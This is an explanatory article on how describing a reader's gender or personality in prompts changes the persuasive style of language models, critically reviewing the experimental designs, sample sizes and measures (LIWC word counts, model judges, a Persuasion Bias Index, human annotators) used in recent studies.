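# Persona and trait prompting as a way to steer the persuasive style of language models

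## What it means to tell a model about its audience

Persona prompting means describing a person in the instructions to a large language model. When the task is to persuade, the description is often of the reader. For example, a user may mention that a message is for a sister, an anxious colleague or a voter who opposes a carbon tax. Trait prompting is a type of persona prompting that names a personality trait and how strongly the person has it. Either can change what the model writes, sometimes without the user intending it. Researchers study these changes because tailoring a message to its reader could help someone write an awkward email, but it could also manipulate people or repeat old prejudices.

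In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 for a persuasive message inviting a sibling to learn a new language with the sender, once with the word "male" before "sibling" and once with "female". The message for the brother emphasised career, skill, challenge and having a partner to practise with, while the message for the sister emphasised love, quality time, fun and an exciting journey. One pair proves little, since a model usually picks its words with some randomness and may answer the same request differently a second time, but it illustrates the sort of difference that larger experiments look for.

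### Whose persona it is

In audience conditioning, the persona in the prompt describes the person the model should persuade. The experimenter varies this description and compares the resulting texts. Such an experiment can show whether and how a model writes differently for women and men, or for calm and anxious people, but not whether those readers would respond differently, because no reader takes part.

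A prompt can also assign the model a persona. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, told Llama 3 that it was a journalist for either a tabloid or a scientific magazine, then asked it only to paraphrase short texts. The tabloid persona produced much more persuasive-sounding paraphrases than the scientific one. Because the prompts did not describe a reader, this result concerns how a role affects the model's style and is not evidence that the model adapts to its audience.

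In the remaining arrangement, a model plays the audience. Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, had one model argue while another played a "client" from a written profile of personality and speaking style, which the arguing model normally could not see. This setup can quickly compare many persuaders and show which does best against clients of that kind. Whether the ranking holds for people depends on how closely the simulated client resembles a person. To check this, the researchers had five participants hold 50 conversations with a fixed persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated clients built from the participants' descriptions of themselves. Scores from the human and simulated conversations correlated moderately, at about 0.45 to 0.50, but the sample was only five people.

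The use of simulated people is nonetheless growing. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) lists uses in market research, testing recommender systems and trying out web pages before release. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experimental literature, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would markedly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants showed no significant change compared with those in the non-personalised conditions.

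The literature has no settled way of separating these arrangements. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalisation, where it belongs to the user. *The Pragmatic Persona* (2026) keeps that division, while *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) separates personalisation from the simulation of human participants. Persuasion fits neither scheme neatly, because a user who asks for help with a message to their sister is the sender, and the description given to the model is of the sister, who never sees the conversation.

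Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies and found that prompts describing the user, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids.", were grouped under the same heading as prompts instructing the model, such as "You are a conservative person." The claim that "personas change how persuasively a model writes" is therefore unclear unless we know whose persona the prompt contained. An experiment that uses "you are an anxious person" tests the effect of a trait assigned to the model, while one that uses "your reader is an anxious person" tests the effect of telling the model about its audience.

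### Traits and appeals

Most work on personality in this area uses the Big Five, a psychological model that uses questionnaires to score people on five traits. Each trait is a continuous scale, so "high" and "low" are relative to other people. A low score is closer to the trait's opposite, so someone low in neuroticism is calm. In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) used earlier psychological research to propose what language should work on people who score high. The last column of the table gives their expectations.

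| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Low scorers tend to be | Language expected to persuade high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | curious, imaginative, fond of variety | conventional, happier with the familiar | complex, emotional and creative text |
| Conscientiousness | organised, responsible, goal-directed | spontaneous, less orderly | analytical text, words about achievement |
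| Extraversion | sociable, assertive | reserved | social language, a sense of personal contact |
| Agreeableness | trusting, tolerant, cooperative | competitive, less trusting | positive emotion, little talk of conflict |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry and low mood | calm, emotionally stable | negative emotion such as anxiety, sadness or anger |

When a prompt mentions "a high level of neuroticism" without a questionnaire score, the model has to infer what such a person is like, and its inference may not match the psychologists' scale.

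For the messages themselves, researchers borrow a vocabulary of appeals, much of it old. Aristotle distinguished logos, the appeal to reasoning and evidence, from pathos, the appeal to emotion, and ethos, the appeal to the credibility of the speaker or source. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of six principles of influence is more specific about the lever a message pulls:

- reciprocity: people feel they should return a favour;
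- commitment and consistency: people want to act in line with what they have already done, valued or promised;
- liking: people yield more easily to someone friendly, similar or complimentary;
- authority: people defer to experts, rules and institutions;
- scarcity: people want what is rare or about to run out;
- social proof: people do what they see others doing.

Social psychologists distinguish agentic language, which stresses competence, independence, assertiveness and the achievement of goals, from communal language, which stresses warmth, cooperation and relationships. In the sibling example, the brother's message is more agentic and the sister's is more communal.

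These categories overlap. An endorsement from a doctor is an appeal to authority in Cialdini's sense and also adds to ethos. Trustworthiness appears in the definition of ethos and in the definition of communal language that Pauli and colleagues used to score their texts. They accept the overlap and compare two messages on each category separately. This is reasonable, but a message that scores higher on several categories may differ from the other in only one underlying way.

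### Wording, strategy and effect

Differences in wording are the easiest to find. When Pauli and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for a message persuading a teacher to hold class outdoors, the version for a male teacher ended with "sir", which could be deleted without changing the argument.

A change in rhetorical strategy alters the kind of appeal a message relies on. The same researchers requested a message asking a friend to donate to charity. The version for a female friend praised her "generosity and compassion" and looked forward to a better future together, which is mostly pathos. The version for a male friend began with the sender's respect for him and his supposed wish to make a positive impact, and invited him to act on values he already held. Strategy and wording can change independently. A model may replace "fun" with "rewarding" throughout and make the same appeal, or it may change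 the appeal by replacing a statistic with an anecdote while keeping a plain vocabulary.

A more persuasive style may not persuade more people. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent measure persuasive language, which they define as a style of writing that aims to influence a reader, whether or not it succeeds. Noels and colleagues count only changes in what people believe, feel, intend or do as primary outcomes, and treat ratings of a message's quality or credibility as proxies. Even when people rate something as persuasive, it may not have changed their minds. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more after they talked to a model that disagreed with them. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because people who already agreed with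 the model had little room to move further.

### The human findings behind the question

The idea of matching arguments to personality is older than chatbots. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested it on disputed issues such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They first measured the Big Five traits of 637 people recruited online, using a ten-item questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 7. Participants then stated their view on a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?", read one text and answered again with the text still in front of them. The text was either a balanced professional summary of both sides, or a factual or emotional exchange from an online debate forum.

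Across 5,185 responses, people's views changed somewhat after reading each of the three kinds of text. Views shifted most after the balanced summaries, by an average of 0.62 points among people who began nearer the middle and 0.50 among those with an extreme initial belief, compared with 0.27 to 0.39 after the forum exchanges. Factual and emotional exchanges did not differ overall. The size of these shifts is hard to judge because the paper describes the answer scale as running from −5 to 5 in one place and treats it as running from 1 to 5 in another. A balanced summary does not favour either side, so the shift after reading one measures change of opinion rather than persuasion towards a chosen position. Some of that shift may also be ordinary inconsistency in how people set a slider, since no group answered twice without reading anything.

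The evidence on personality is more indirect than later citations of the study might suggest. Lukin and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to predict whether a person's view would shift strongly one way, strongly the other way or not much, then tested whether adding personality scores improved the prediction. With all five traits added, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges. It rose much less for factual exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49, and for the summaries, from 0.51 to 0.52. When traits were added one at a time, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness each improved the predictions for emotional exchanges, and agreeableness also did so for factual ones.

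Better prediction shows that a trait is related to how people respond, but does not by itself show the direction of the relationship. The classifier would improve just as much if open people resisted emotional arguments as if they yielded to them. The paper still states a direction, but does so inconsistently. According to the abstract, conscientious, open and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, while according to the introduction, emotional arguments suit conscientious people and factual ones suit agreeable people. The safest summary is that personality made a difference to how people responded to these arguments, most visibly when the arguments were emotional.

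Later researchers asked whether language models adapt their arguments when a prompt states the reader's personality. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested this with disputed questions based on those in the 2017 study. The human results give little support to some of the expectations in the table above. According to the table, conscientious readers should respond to analysis and achievement, but Lukin and colleagues found that conscientiousness helped predict reactions to emotional exchanges and not to factual ones. A model could therefore follow the textbook description of a trait and still misjudge the people who have it. In a preliminary test, Lukin and colleagues also found that continuous trait scores predicted better than bins of low, medium and high, but prompts about personality usually use those three coarse labels.

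### Tailoring or stereotype

If a model writes differently for different readers, it may be usefully tailoring its text, as a good speaker does after learning who is in the audience, or it may be replacing the individual reader with a stereotype of their group.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found the same ambiguity outside persuasion when they asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), while others only hinted at it, through dialect or the mention of an organisation associated with a racial group. The researchers take a statement of race, but not a hint, as a sign that the user wants race to count. When the user's race was stated, the recommendations shifted towards places with more residents or students of that race. Hints usually produced a smaller shift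 in the same direction. Since the shift could occur whether or not the user had asked for it, the recommendation alone could not show whether the chatbot was personalising or stereotyping.

In persuasion, the user's wishes are even harder to infer. Someone who types "my female sibling" may want a message tailored to a woman, or may just be describing a sister. Pauli and colleagues also introduced each model to its task as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", which comes close to inviting adaptation. But when Llama 3.3 wrote against a carbon tax, it opened the version for women with "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting" and warned men about job losses in male-dominated industries. Pauli and colleagues regard such differences as stereotypes that could reinforce traditional gender roles, though they grant that personalisation may be desirable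 in many applications. They did not measure which style works better on which readers. Measuring that would not fully settle the dispute, because a woman may see an appeal as a stereotype even if it persuades most women.

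## Designing prompts that isolate the effect of the audience

To show that a model adapts to a reader, an experimenter has to change only the description of the reader and compare the replies. If something else in the prompt changes too, it could explain any difference between them. Replies also vary randomly, so two can differ even if the description had no effect. Most published experiments control the wording of the prompts more carefully than they control for this random variation.

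### One template, 600 prompts

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues built all their prompts by filling slots in one template. A prompt might tell the model that it wants to convince "your female interlocutor with a high level of neuroticism" and then give a yes-or-no answer to a disputed question, though the grammar leaves some doubt about whose answer it is. It would then end with "Use emotional arguments to change her mind."

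| Slot | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | female, male | 2 |
| Trait level | low, medium, high | 3 |
| Trait | the Big Five | 5 |
| Belief | yes, no | 2 |
| Question | death penalty, gay marriage, abortion, illegal immigration, climate change | 5 |
| Kind of argument | emotional, rational | 2 |

This is a factorial design, which means it includes every combination of the values. There are 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations, and sending each one to 19 models gives 11,400 prompts. A seventh slot, for "her" or "his", adds no combinations because the gender determines it.

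This design pairs women and men equally often with every trait, question and kind of argument, so a difference between the average replies for each gender cannot arise because the women got more of the death penalty prompts. Researchers can also use the same replies to study gender, personality and kind of argument, separately or in combination.

The paper reports 600 prompts for 600 combinations, with 300 prompts for each gender and 120 for each trait, so each combination ran only once per model. Suppose a model's emotional argument against the death penalty mentions fear more often when the reader is a highly neurotic woman than when she is a calm one. The trait may be responsible, or the model may have mentioned fear more by chance. Without a second reply to either prompt, we can't tell how much the model's replies vary when the prompt stays the same.

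For each trait, each model received 40 prompts at the high level and 40 at the low level, and averaging over 40 replies cancels out much of the random variation. But the researchers predicted the frequency of each type of word from the trait level alone, so differences between, say, texts about abortion and texts about the climate counted as noise. Matching each "high" reply with the "low" reply that shared its other five values would have removed those differences. Matching would also have kept the comparison balanced after refusals reduced the 11,400 replies to 9,171. The researchers then averaged each effect over only the models in which it was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate its size, because noisy estimates are more likely to reach significance when they happen to be large.

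Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues acknowledge that replies vary and that they did not test other settings, such as temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most probable wording. They argue that the tendency they found is stable across models. This agreement is good evidence against chance, because random variation in one model's wording does not affect another's. It gives less support to the paper's comparisons of individual models, because the result for each model is based only on that model's replies.

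Another weakness of the template is that it includes no instruction to write a message. Some models addressed the reader directly, while others gave advice on how to do so. The paper's example of the most anger-related language is advice from GPT-4 Turbo on handling someone low in agreeableness. A word count will treat such advice as the persuasive message, even when the advice only repeats the description in the prompt.

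### Pairs that differ in one word

Pauli and colleagues avoided this last problem by asking each model to return only the message or argument, in two or three sentences. They also changed much less between prompts. For a request to write a message asking "my coworker" to swap lunch shifts, they made one version with "my female coworker" and another with "my male coworker". For political arguments, they added a phrase about targeting a female or male audience. Since the two versions of a request differ in only one word, a consistent difference between the replies must come from that word.

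The researchers used 150 requests for messages and 150 for arguments. Each request had two versions, which gave 600 replies per model, the same number as in the factorial design. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests. The researchers asked it for 175 of each kind, kept the first 150 and sorted them by topic to check that they were varied. The messages cover leisure, work, home, health and several other areas. The requests for arguments, which are political, cover only about 75 issues because each issue appears once for and once against. None of the issues is about immigration.

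Here too, each version got a single reply, in most cases at the models' default settings, so a difference within one pair could be random. Random variation alone should make the woman's message warmer about as often as the man's, so Pauli and colleagues tested whether the differences leaned in one direction across all the pairs. This is a sound test of whether a model treats the two genders differently on average, but it cannot show which requests produce the difference.

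Only 6% of the message pairs written by Llama 3.3 showed no difference in any of the 19 categories of persuasive language that a model judge scored. The other 94% may differ for reasons other than the single word changed in the prompt. Two replies to an identical prompt would usually differ too, and the judge had instructions to avoid a score of zero whenever it could find a minor difference. Using the same judge to compare pairs of replies to the same version of the prompt would show how much difference to expect from chance.

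With such tight control, the experiment shows only the effect of "female" compared with "male" in short texts. Both versions included the same "skilled rhetorician" instruction, so it cannot explain the direction of the difference, but it may have made the difference larger.

### Minimal and context-rich prompts

Real requests usually contain more than a reader's gender. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) used prompts with two levels of detail to ask three models for 50-word messages in favour of either fossil fuels or clean energy. The minimal prompt gave only the reader's age group and gender, as in "encouraging Senior (65+), Male to adopt Pro-Energy". The context-rich prompt added a region of the United States and a theme such as patriotism or human health.

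The minimal design combined two genders, four age groups and two positions on energy, which produced 16 messages per model, or 48 across the three models. The context-rich design had five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy. Multiplying those 11 themes by five regions and eight combinations of age and gender gives 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in total. Both counts imply one message per combination.

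The minimal prompts come closer to showing what a model associates with a group, because they contain little else that could shape the message. The context-rich prompts more closely resemble what a campaign might type, and they show whether a difference holds across themes and regions. Comparing the two should show whether context makes the model rely more on age and gender.

Islam concludes that it does, but the experiment does not establish this for persuasive style. Each model wrote only eight minimal messages for women and eight for men. Islam judged this too few to test style and persuasion, and ran those tests only on the context-rich messages. Islam analyzed vocabulary in both sets, but the results are hard to compare because the analysis counted broad categories of words in the minimal messages and looked for distinctive nouns and adjectives in the context-rich ones.

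A direct test would measure the gap between messages for women and for men in the same way under both conditions, then subtract one gap from the other. The result combines the random error of four groups of replies instead of two, so each group needs twice as many replies for the same precision. If context did widen the gap, a further experiment would have to add the theme and the region separately to find out which was responsible.

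### A control with no audience information

None of these three comparisons includes a prompt that leaves out the description being tested. Without one, we can see that two audiences get different messages, but not how each message differs from the model's usual style. If messages to women are more affectionate than messages to men, the model may be adding affection for women, removing it for men, or both. Similarly, a message for a highly neurotic reader may contain more anxious words than one for a calm reader only because the model used fewer than usual for the calm reader.

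Pauli and colleagues could have used their original requests, written before they added "female" or "male", as a control. These mention a coworker or a friend without stating a gender, and running them as a third version would have taken 300 more replies per model. The model may still assume a gender, so the control is not perfectly neutral, but it shows what a user gets without specifying one. A detail that should not matter, such as "my left-handed coworker", may also be worth including. If that changes the message as much as "my female coworker" does, the model may be reacting to the presence of any personal detail.

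A control prompt must leave out the audience and change nothing else. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) added a baseline to replies collected with the 600-prompt template, but the baseline changes more than the audience. Its prompt keeps the question and the answer to it, mentions only "an interlocutor" and ends with "Write arguments to change someone's mind." It omits the gender, trait and trait level, but it also omits the instruction to use emotional or rational arguments and words the task slightly differently.

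If the emotional prompts produce more anxious language than the baseline, the cause could be the word "emotional" or the descriptions of the reader, a fifth of which concern neuroticism. The baseline differs from the template in both respects, as the table shows.

| | Prompt names the kind of argument | Prompt does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes the reader | the 600-prompt template | not tested |
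| Prompt does not describe the reader | not tested | the 2025 baseline |

The researchers wanted to know what kind of persuasion the models favour by default, so it makes sense not to name one in the prompt. To isolate the effect of the audience, they would need the lower left cell. It requires only 20 prompts, one for each combination of question, answer and kind of argument. Running each prompt 30 times would produce 600 replies, the same number as the template produced.

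The baseline's one advantage over the other designs is that the researchers ran each version 60 times per model, so its replies can show how much a model varies when the prompt stays the same.

### How many replies are enough

Random variation depends on the task and on what is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 replies to each prompt from each model. Differences between replies by the same model to the same prompt made up about 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 34% of the variance in their number. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in number. Counting the ideas in one reply per prompt would therefore reveal very little about the effect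 of the prompts. This task was not persuasion, but some of the prompts differed by far more than one word about a reader.

Haase and colleagues point out that replies can vary slightly even with the temperature set to zero, because of how the hardware runs calculations in parallel. Zero is also not the setting most users have, so a difference found there may not be typical of the messages they receive.

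Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) faced the same difficulty in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They estimated how much users would value replies from different models, so as to send each prompt to the most suitable one. The value of a model's reply varied from one attempt to the next by about as much as they hoped to gain by choosing the right model.

Suppose a model writes five messages for a calm reader and five for an anxious one, all for the same request, and we measure the percentage of words that express emotion.

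| Invented reply | Calm reader | Anxious reader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |

With one reply per reader, the experimenter could have found a large effect in either direction. Five are better but still too few. Replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation, *s*, of about 0.7 points. With *n* replies per version, the standard error of the difference is *s* × √(2/*n*), which is roughly how far the measured difference tends to be from the true one. For five replies that is 0.44, almost as large as the measured difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +1.5, so these replies are compatible with no effect.

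Suppose the true difference is 0.5 points. The next table shows how often an experiment of each size would show the difference in the wrong direction, and how often a standard test at the 5% level would detect it.

| Replies per version | Standard error | Chance of pointing the wrong way | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 31% | no test possible |
| 5 | 0.44 | 13% | about 17% |
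| 10 | 0.31 | 6% | about 33% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1% | about 60% |
| 32 | 0.18 | under 1% | about 80% |

A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detection, is *n* ≈ 16 × (*s*/*d*)², where *n* is the number of replies per version and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Here *n* is about 32. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large would take about 125. A short pilot that repeats one prompt about 20 times gives a rough value of *s* for the measure being used.

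All of this concerns a single request, and even 1,000 replies to it would not show what happens with others. Results can depend heavily on the particular material in a prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), adding an example to the prompt seemed to raise a model's accuracy on questions about videos by 16.09 points. When the researchers repeated the test with five different draws of examples, the average gain was 5.88 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

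For a claim about requests in general, it is therefore better to spread a fixed number of replies over many requests than to repeat a few requests many times. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the true effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and that each version gets 150 replies. Five requests with 30 replies each would give a standard error of about 0.16 for the average effect. Using 150 requests with one reply each, as in the design that Pauli and colleagues used, would reduce it to about 0.08. With 75 requests and two replies each, it would be about 0.09, and the second reply would make it possible to separate real differences between requests from chance.

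## Measuring a change in rhetorical strategy

Researchers have to turn a model's replies into numbers, and different measures can give different results for the same pair of messages. Suppose a model writes two advertisements for a heat pump. The one for a calm reader is "A heat pump will cut your bills." The one for an anxious reader is "Your boiler could fail in January, with the baby asleep upstairs." Most people would say that the strategy has changed from a practical benefit to a fear appeal, which persuades by describing a threat, but whether a study records that change depends on how it measures rhetoric.

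### Counting words with LIWC

LIWC contains more than 100 dictionaries, each a list of words and word stems that psychologists associate with a category such as anxiety or achievement. For each category, the software reports the percentage of words in a text that match the list. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words and 10 affiliation words, which scores 5.0% and 1.0% in those categories. A word can count in several categories. Every anger word is also a negative-emotion word and an emotion word, so a rise in all three may come from the same few words.

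The method takes little computation, gives the same text the same score every time and lets anyone look up which words produced the score. But it doesn't account for how the words are used in the sentence. The boiler message contains none of the obvious anxiety words, such as "worry", "fear" or "afraid", so it would probably score zero for anxiety. "Don't worry, there is nothing to fear" would score about 29%, because two of its seven words are on the list. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), a literature review, gives a similar example in which LIWC detects positive emotion in "This is not good".

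A count of anxiety words can therefore only suggest a fear appeal. To confirm one, a reader has to check that the words describe a threat and that the message presents its position as the way to avoid it. In the 2024 study by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, the reply with the most anxiety words, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meets both conditions. It called the consequences of climate change "truly terrifying", listed disasters and shortages, and then presented lower emissions as a way for the reader to feel in control.

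Other top-scoring replies in the study are less convincing examples of their categories. GPT-4 Turbo's advice on handling a disagreeable reader, which scored highest for anger, is a measured list of arguments for the death penalty. The reply with the most words about interpersonal conflict argues against the death penalty. The researchers' examples of such words are "fight", "kill" and "attack", which an argument about executions can hardly avoid, even if it treats the reader gently.

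LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument" but argue that errors matter less in longer texts. Someone who writes "he's mad for her" will add one word to the anger count, but will probably use several happy words too. The software engineering review defends LIWC similarly for large collections of text. This defence works when the errors are equally common in the groups being compared. If a model says "don't worry" more often to anxious readers than to calm ones, LIWC will inflate the anxiety score more for the messages to anxious readers. Collecting more messages will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias.

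LIWC's developers advise scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words, which is about the length of the two- or three-sentence messages that Pauli and colleagues collected. One word is 2% of a 50-word message and 0.4% of a 250-word reply, so an average difference of 0.4 percentage points between two audiences may amount to one extra word per 250-word reply.

Category names can also mislead. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2025) used LIWC's cognition words as a sign of rational persuasion and its affect words as a sign of emotional persuasion. But the cognition category includes both tentative words and words of certainty, so a text can score as more rational by hedging or by insisting. In their study, prompts for emotional arguments produced more cognition words than prompts for rational arguments.

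*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) examines software that classifies texts for signs of depression. It concludes that results from word categories like LIWC's need matched controls before researchers can attribute them to a psychological cause. Researchers studying persuasion could usefully also read a random sample of replies, including some with low scores, since fear appeals like the boiler message would be among those. The study also suggests that language models could annotate texts with more attention to context and negation, but warns that their answers depend on the prompt and the choice of model.

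### Asking a model to compare two messages

Pauli and colleagues used a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It received two texts, labelled A and B, with a short definition of each of 19 categories:

- logos, pathos and ethos;
- Cialdini's six principles;
- agentic and communal language;
- three goals a message can have: getting something done, strengthening a relationship, and protecting someone's pride or identity;
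- five tones: direct, polite, formal, playful and affectionate.

For each category, the judge returned a whole number from −3 (much more in text B) to 3 (much more in text A). The definition of pathos includes fear, so the judge should rate the boiler message as more emotional than the one about bills. But the definition also includes joy, excitement and bonding, so a high pathos score does not distinguish a frightening message from a pleasant one.

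Model judges sometimes favour a text because of its position. To correct for this, the researchers had GPT-4o judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. In the experiment on gender, let ε_a be the score with the woman's message first and ε_b the score with it second. The symmetric score is

ε = (ε_a − ε_b) / 2

Suppose the true difference is *t* and the judge adds a bonus *b* to whichever text comes first. The scores in the two orders are then *t* + *b* and −*t* + *b*. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result cancels the bonus and leaves *t*, provided that *b* is the same in both orders and neither score has reached the end of the scale.

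For each category *j*, the researchers averaged the symmetric scores over all *n* pairs:

D_j = (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n) / *n*

A positive D_j means that the women's messages contained more of the category on average, and a negative one that the men's did. To compare models, the researchers added up the sizes of these averages and ignored their signs:

G_T = |D_1| + |D_2| + … + |D_19|

The table shows scores for three invented pairs on three of the categories. Each cell gives the score with the woman's message first, then the score with the order swapped, then the symmetric score.

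| Invented pair | Pathos | Logos | Playful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −2 → 2 | −1, 1 → −1 | 2, −2 → 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1 → 0 | −2, 1 → −1.5 | −2, 2 → −2 |
| 3 | −1, 0 → −0.5 | 1, −1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **D_j** | **0.5** | **−0.5** | **0** |

On pathos in the second pair, the judge preferred whichever message came first, so the symmetric score is zero. Over these three categories, G_T is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. With all 19 categories, G_T could in theory reach 57.

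In the last column, the woman's message is much more playful in one pair and much less playful in another, so the differences cancel out and D_j is zero. A model could therefore change its strategy for every request and still show no average difference.

G_T has the opposite problem. It cannot be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero even when the reader's gender has no effect. If the symmetric scores in each category had a standard deviation of 1, an experiment with 150 pairs and no real effect would still give a G_T of about 1.2. To estimate the value expected by chance for a particular model, a researcher could randomly swap the labels "woman's" and "man's" within pairs, recalculate G_T and repeat this many times. Pauli and colleagues resampled their pairs to test whether two models' gaps differed, but this does not remove the part of G_T that is due to chance.

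The overlap between categories also inflates G_T. One added sentence, such as "You've always been such a caring friend", could raise the scores for liking, affectionate tone, pathos and the relationship goal, and each rise would count separately toward G_T.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

For *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam returned to counting words but combined three counts into a single score for how forceful a message is. The first uses a published dictionary that classifies verbs by how much control they attribute to their subject. If a message has *H* high-agency verbs and *L* low-agency verbs, its agency score is

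A = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*)

The second compares *C* words of certainty, such as "will", "must" and "definitely", with *U* hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "can":

M = (*C* − *U*) / (*C* + *U*)

The third multiplies the number of commands, which a grammar-parsing program identifies, by 0.1:

I = 0.1 × number of commands

The Persuasion Bias Index is the sum A + M + I. A positive score is supposed to indicate assertive, directive persuasion, and a negative score hesitant or deferential persuasion.

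One of the paper's examples is a message that Mistral Large wrote for women aged 25 to 44. It begins "Join the future!", urges them to lead the nation in adopting clean energy, and continues, "Together, we can power our homes and careers with sunshine and wind." Its agency score is −1, which means it contains low-agency verbs from the dictionary and no high-agency ones. "Can" is the only word from either modal list, so M = (0 − 1) / (0 + 1) = −1. Two commands add 0.2, so the index is −1 − 1 + 0.2 = −1.80, among the lowest scores for that group.

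Few readers would call the Mistral message hesitant. "Can" is a hedge in "this can sometimes help", but here it expresses ability, as in most slogans that contain "we can". The index counts both uses as hedges. It also gave M = −1 to a GPT-4o message promising older women that "we can ensure a sustainable world". Changing "can" to "will" in the Mistral message would raise its index from −1.80 to 0.20, the same effect as adding 20 commands. This 2-point change is about nine times the largest average gap between women and men in the paper. Rescoring the messages without "can" on the list of hedges would show how much of that gap depends on this word.

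The heat pump advertisements show the same weakness in the opposite direction. "Will cut your bills" has an M of 1 and "could fail in January" has an M of −1, so this part of the index scores the fear appeal as the weaker message. Because M is a ratio, a message with no words of certainty gets the lowest possible score whether it contains one hedge or five. In a 50-word message, changing one word will often move M between −1, 0 and 1.

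The published averages are confusing too, because the three components do not add up to the index. The paper does not explain why, but its appendix has enough information to work out a likely reason. The table uses GPT-4o's messages for women.

| Component | Published average | Amount that seems to enter the index |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Modal certainty | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Commands | 2.35 | 0.23 |
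| **Sum** | **2.58** | **0.33** |

The published index is 0.33. The average for commands appears to be the raw count, before multiplication by 0.1. The average for agency appears to cover only messages that contain a verb from the dictionary, while the index counts messages without one as zero. According to the appendix, 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages have an agency score. If half of these were for women, the components add up to the published index to four decimal places. The same calculation reproduces the other five published averages, with numbers of messages for women and men that match the totals in the appendix.

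Only 70 of Llama 3.3's 440 messages have an agency score, so for the other 84% the index consists only of modal words and commands. A zero for agency may mean that strong and weak verbs balance, or that none of the verbs are in the dictionary.

Islam compared the index with VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is, and found almost no correlation. This shows that the index is not just a measure of positivity. It does not show that the index measures forcefulness, because random numbers would also have almost no correlation with VADER. Showing that would require comparing the index with people's ratings of how forceful the messages are. Islam suggests adding human judgements in future work.

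### Human annotators

People can recognise a threat that uses no anxiety words, but they are slow and often disagree. For their 2025 paper, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues had four researchers with backgrounds in psychology, sociology and AI read 517 replies, a random tenth of those they had collected. Each researcher marked which of Cialdini's six principles each reply used, and a principle counted as present if at least three of the four had marked it.

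If the four work independently, the effect of this rule depends on how easy a principle is to spot.

| Chance that one annotator marks the principle | Chance that at least three of four do |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 3% |

The rule removes most false alarms, but it also discards many real but subtle uses of a principle. An appeal to authority that names an organisation is easy to see, while an appeal to consistency may only hint that the reader already holds some value. Some of the reported differences in how common the principles are may therefore reflect how visible each one is. The researchers' account of the procedure gives no measure of agreement, which would help readers judge how often this happened.

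The annotators may also have been able to guess the prompt. Some replies in the 2024 dataset the researchers drew from contain a statement that "emotional arguments" or "rational arguments" will follow. An annotator who reads such a statement may look harder for the principles that seem to match it. Removing these statements before annotation would reduce this risk.

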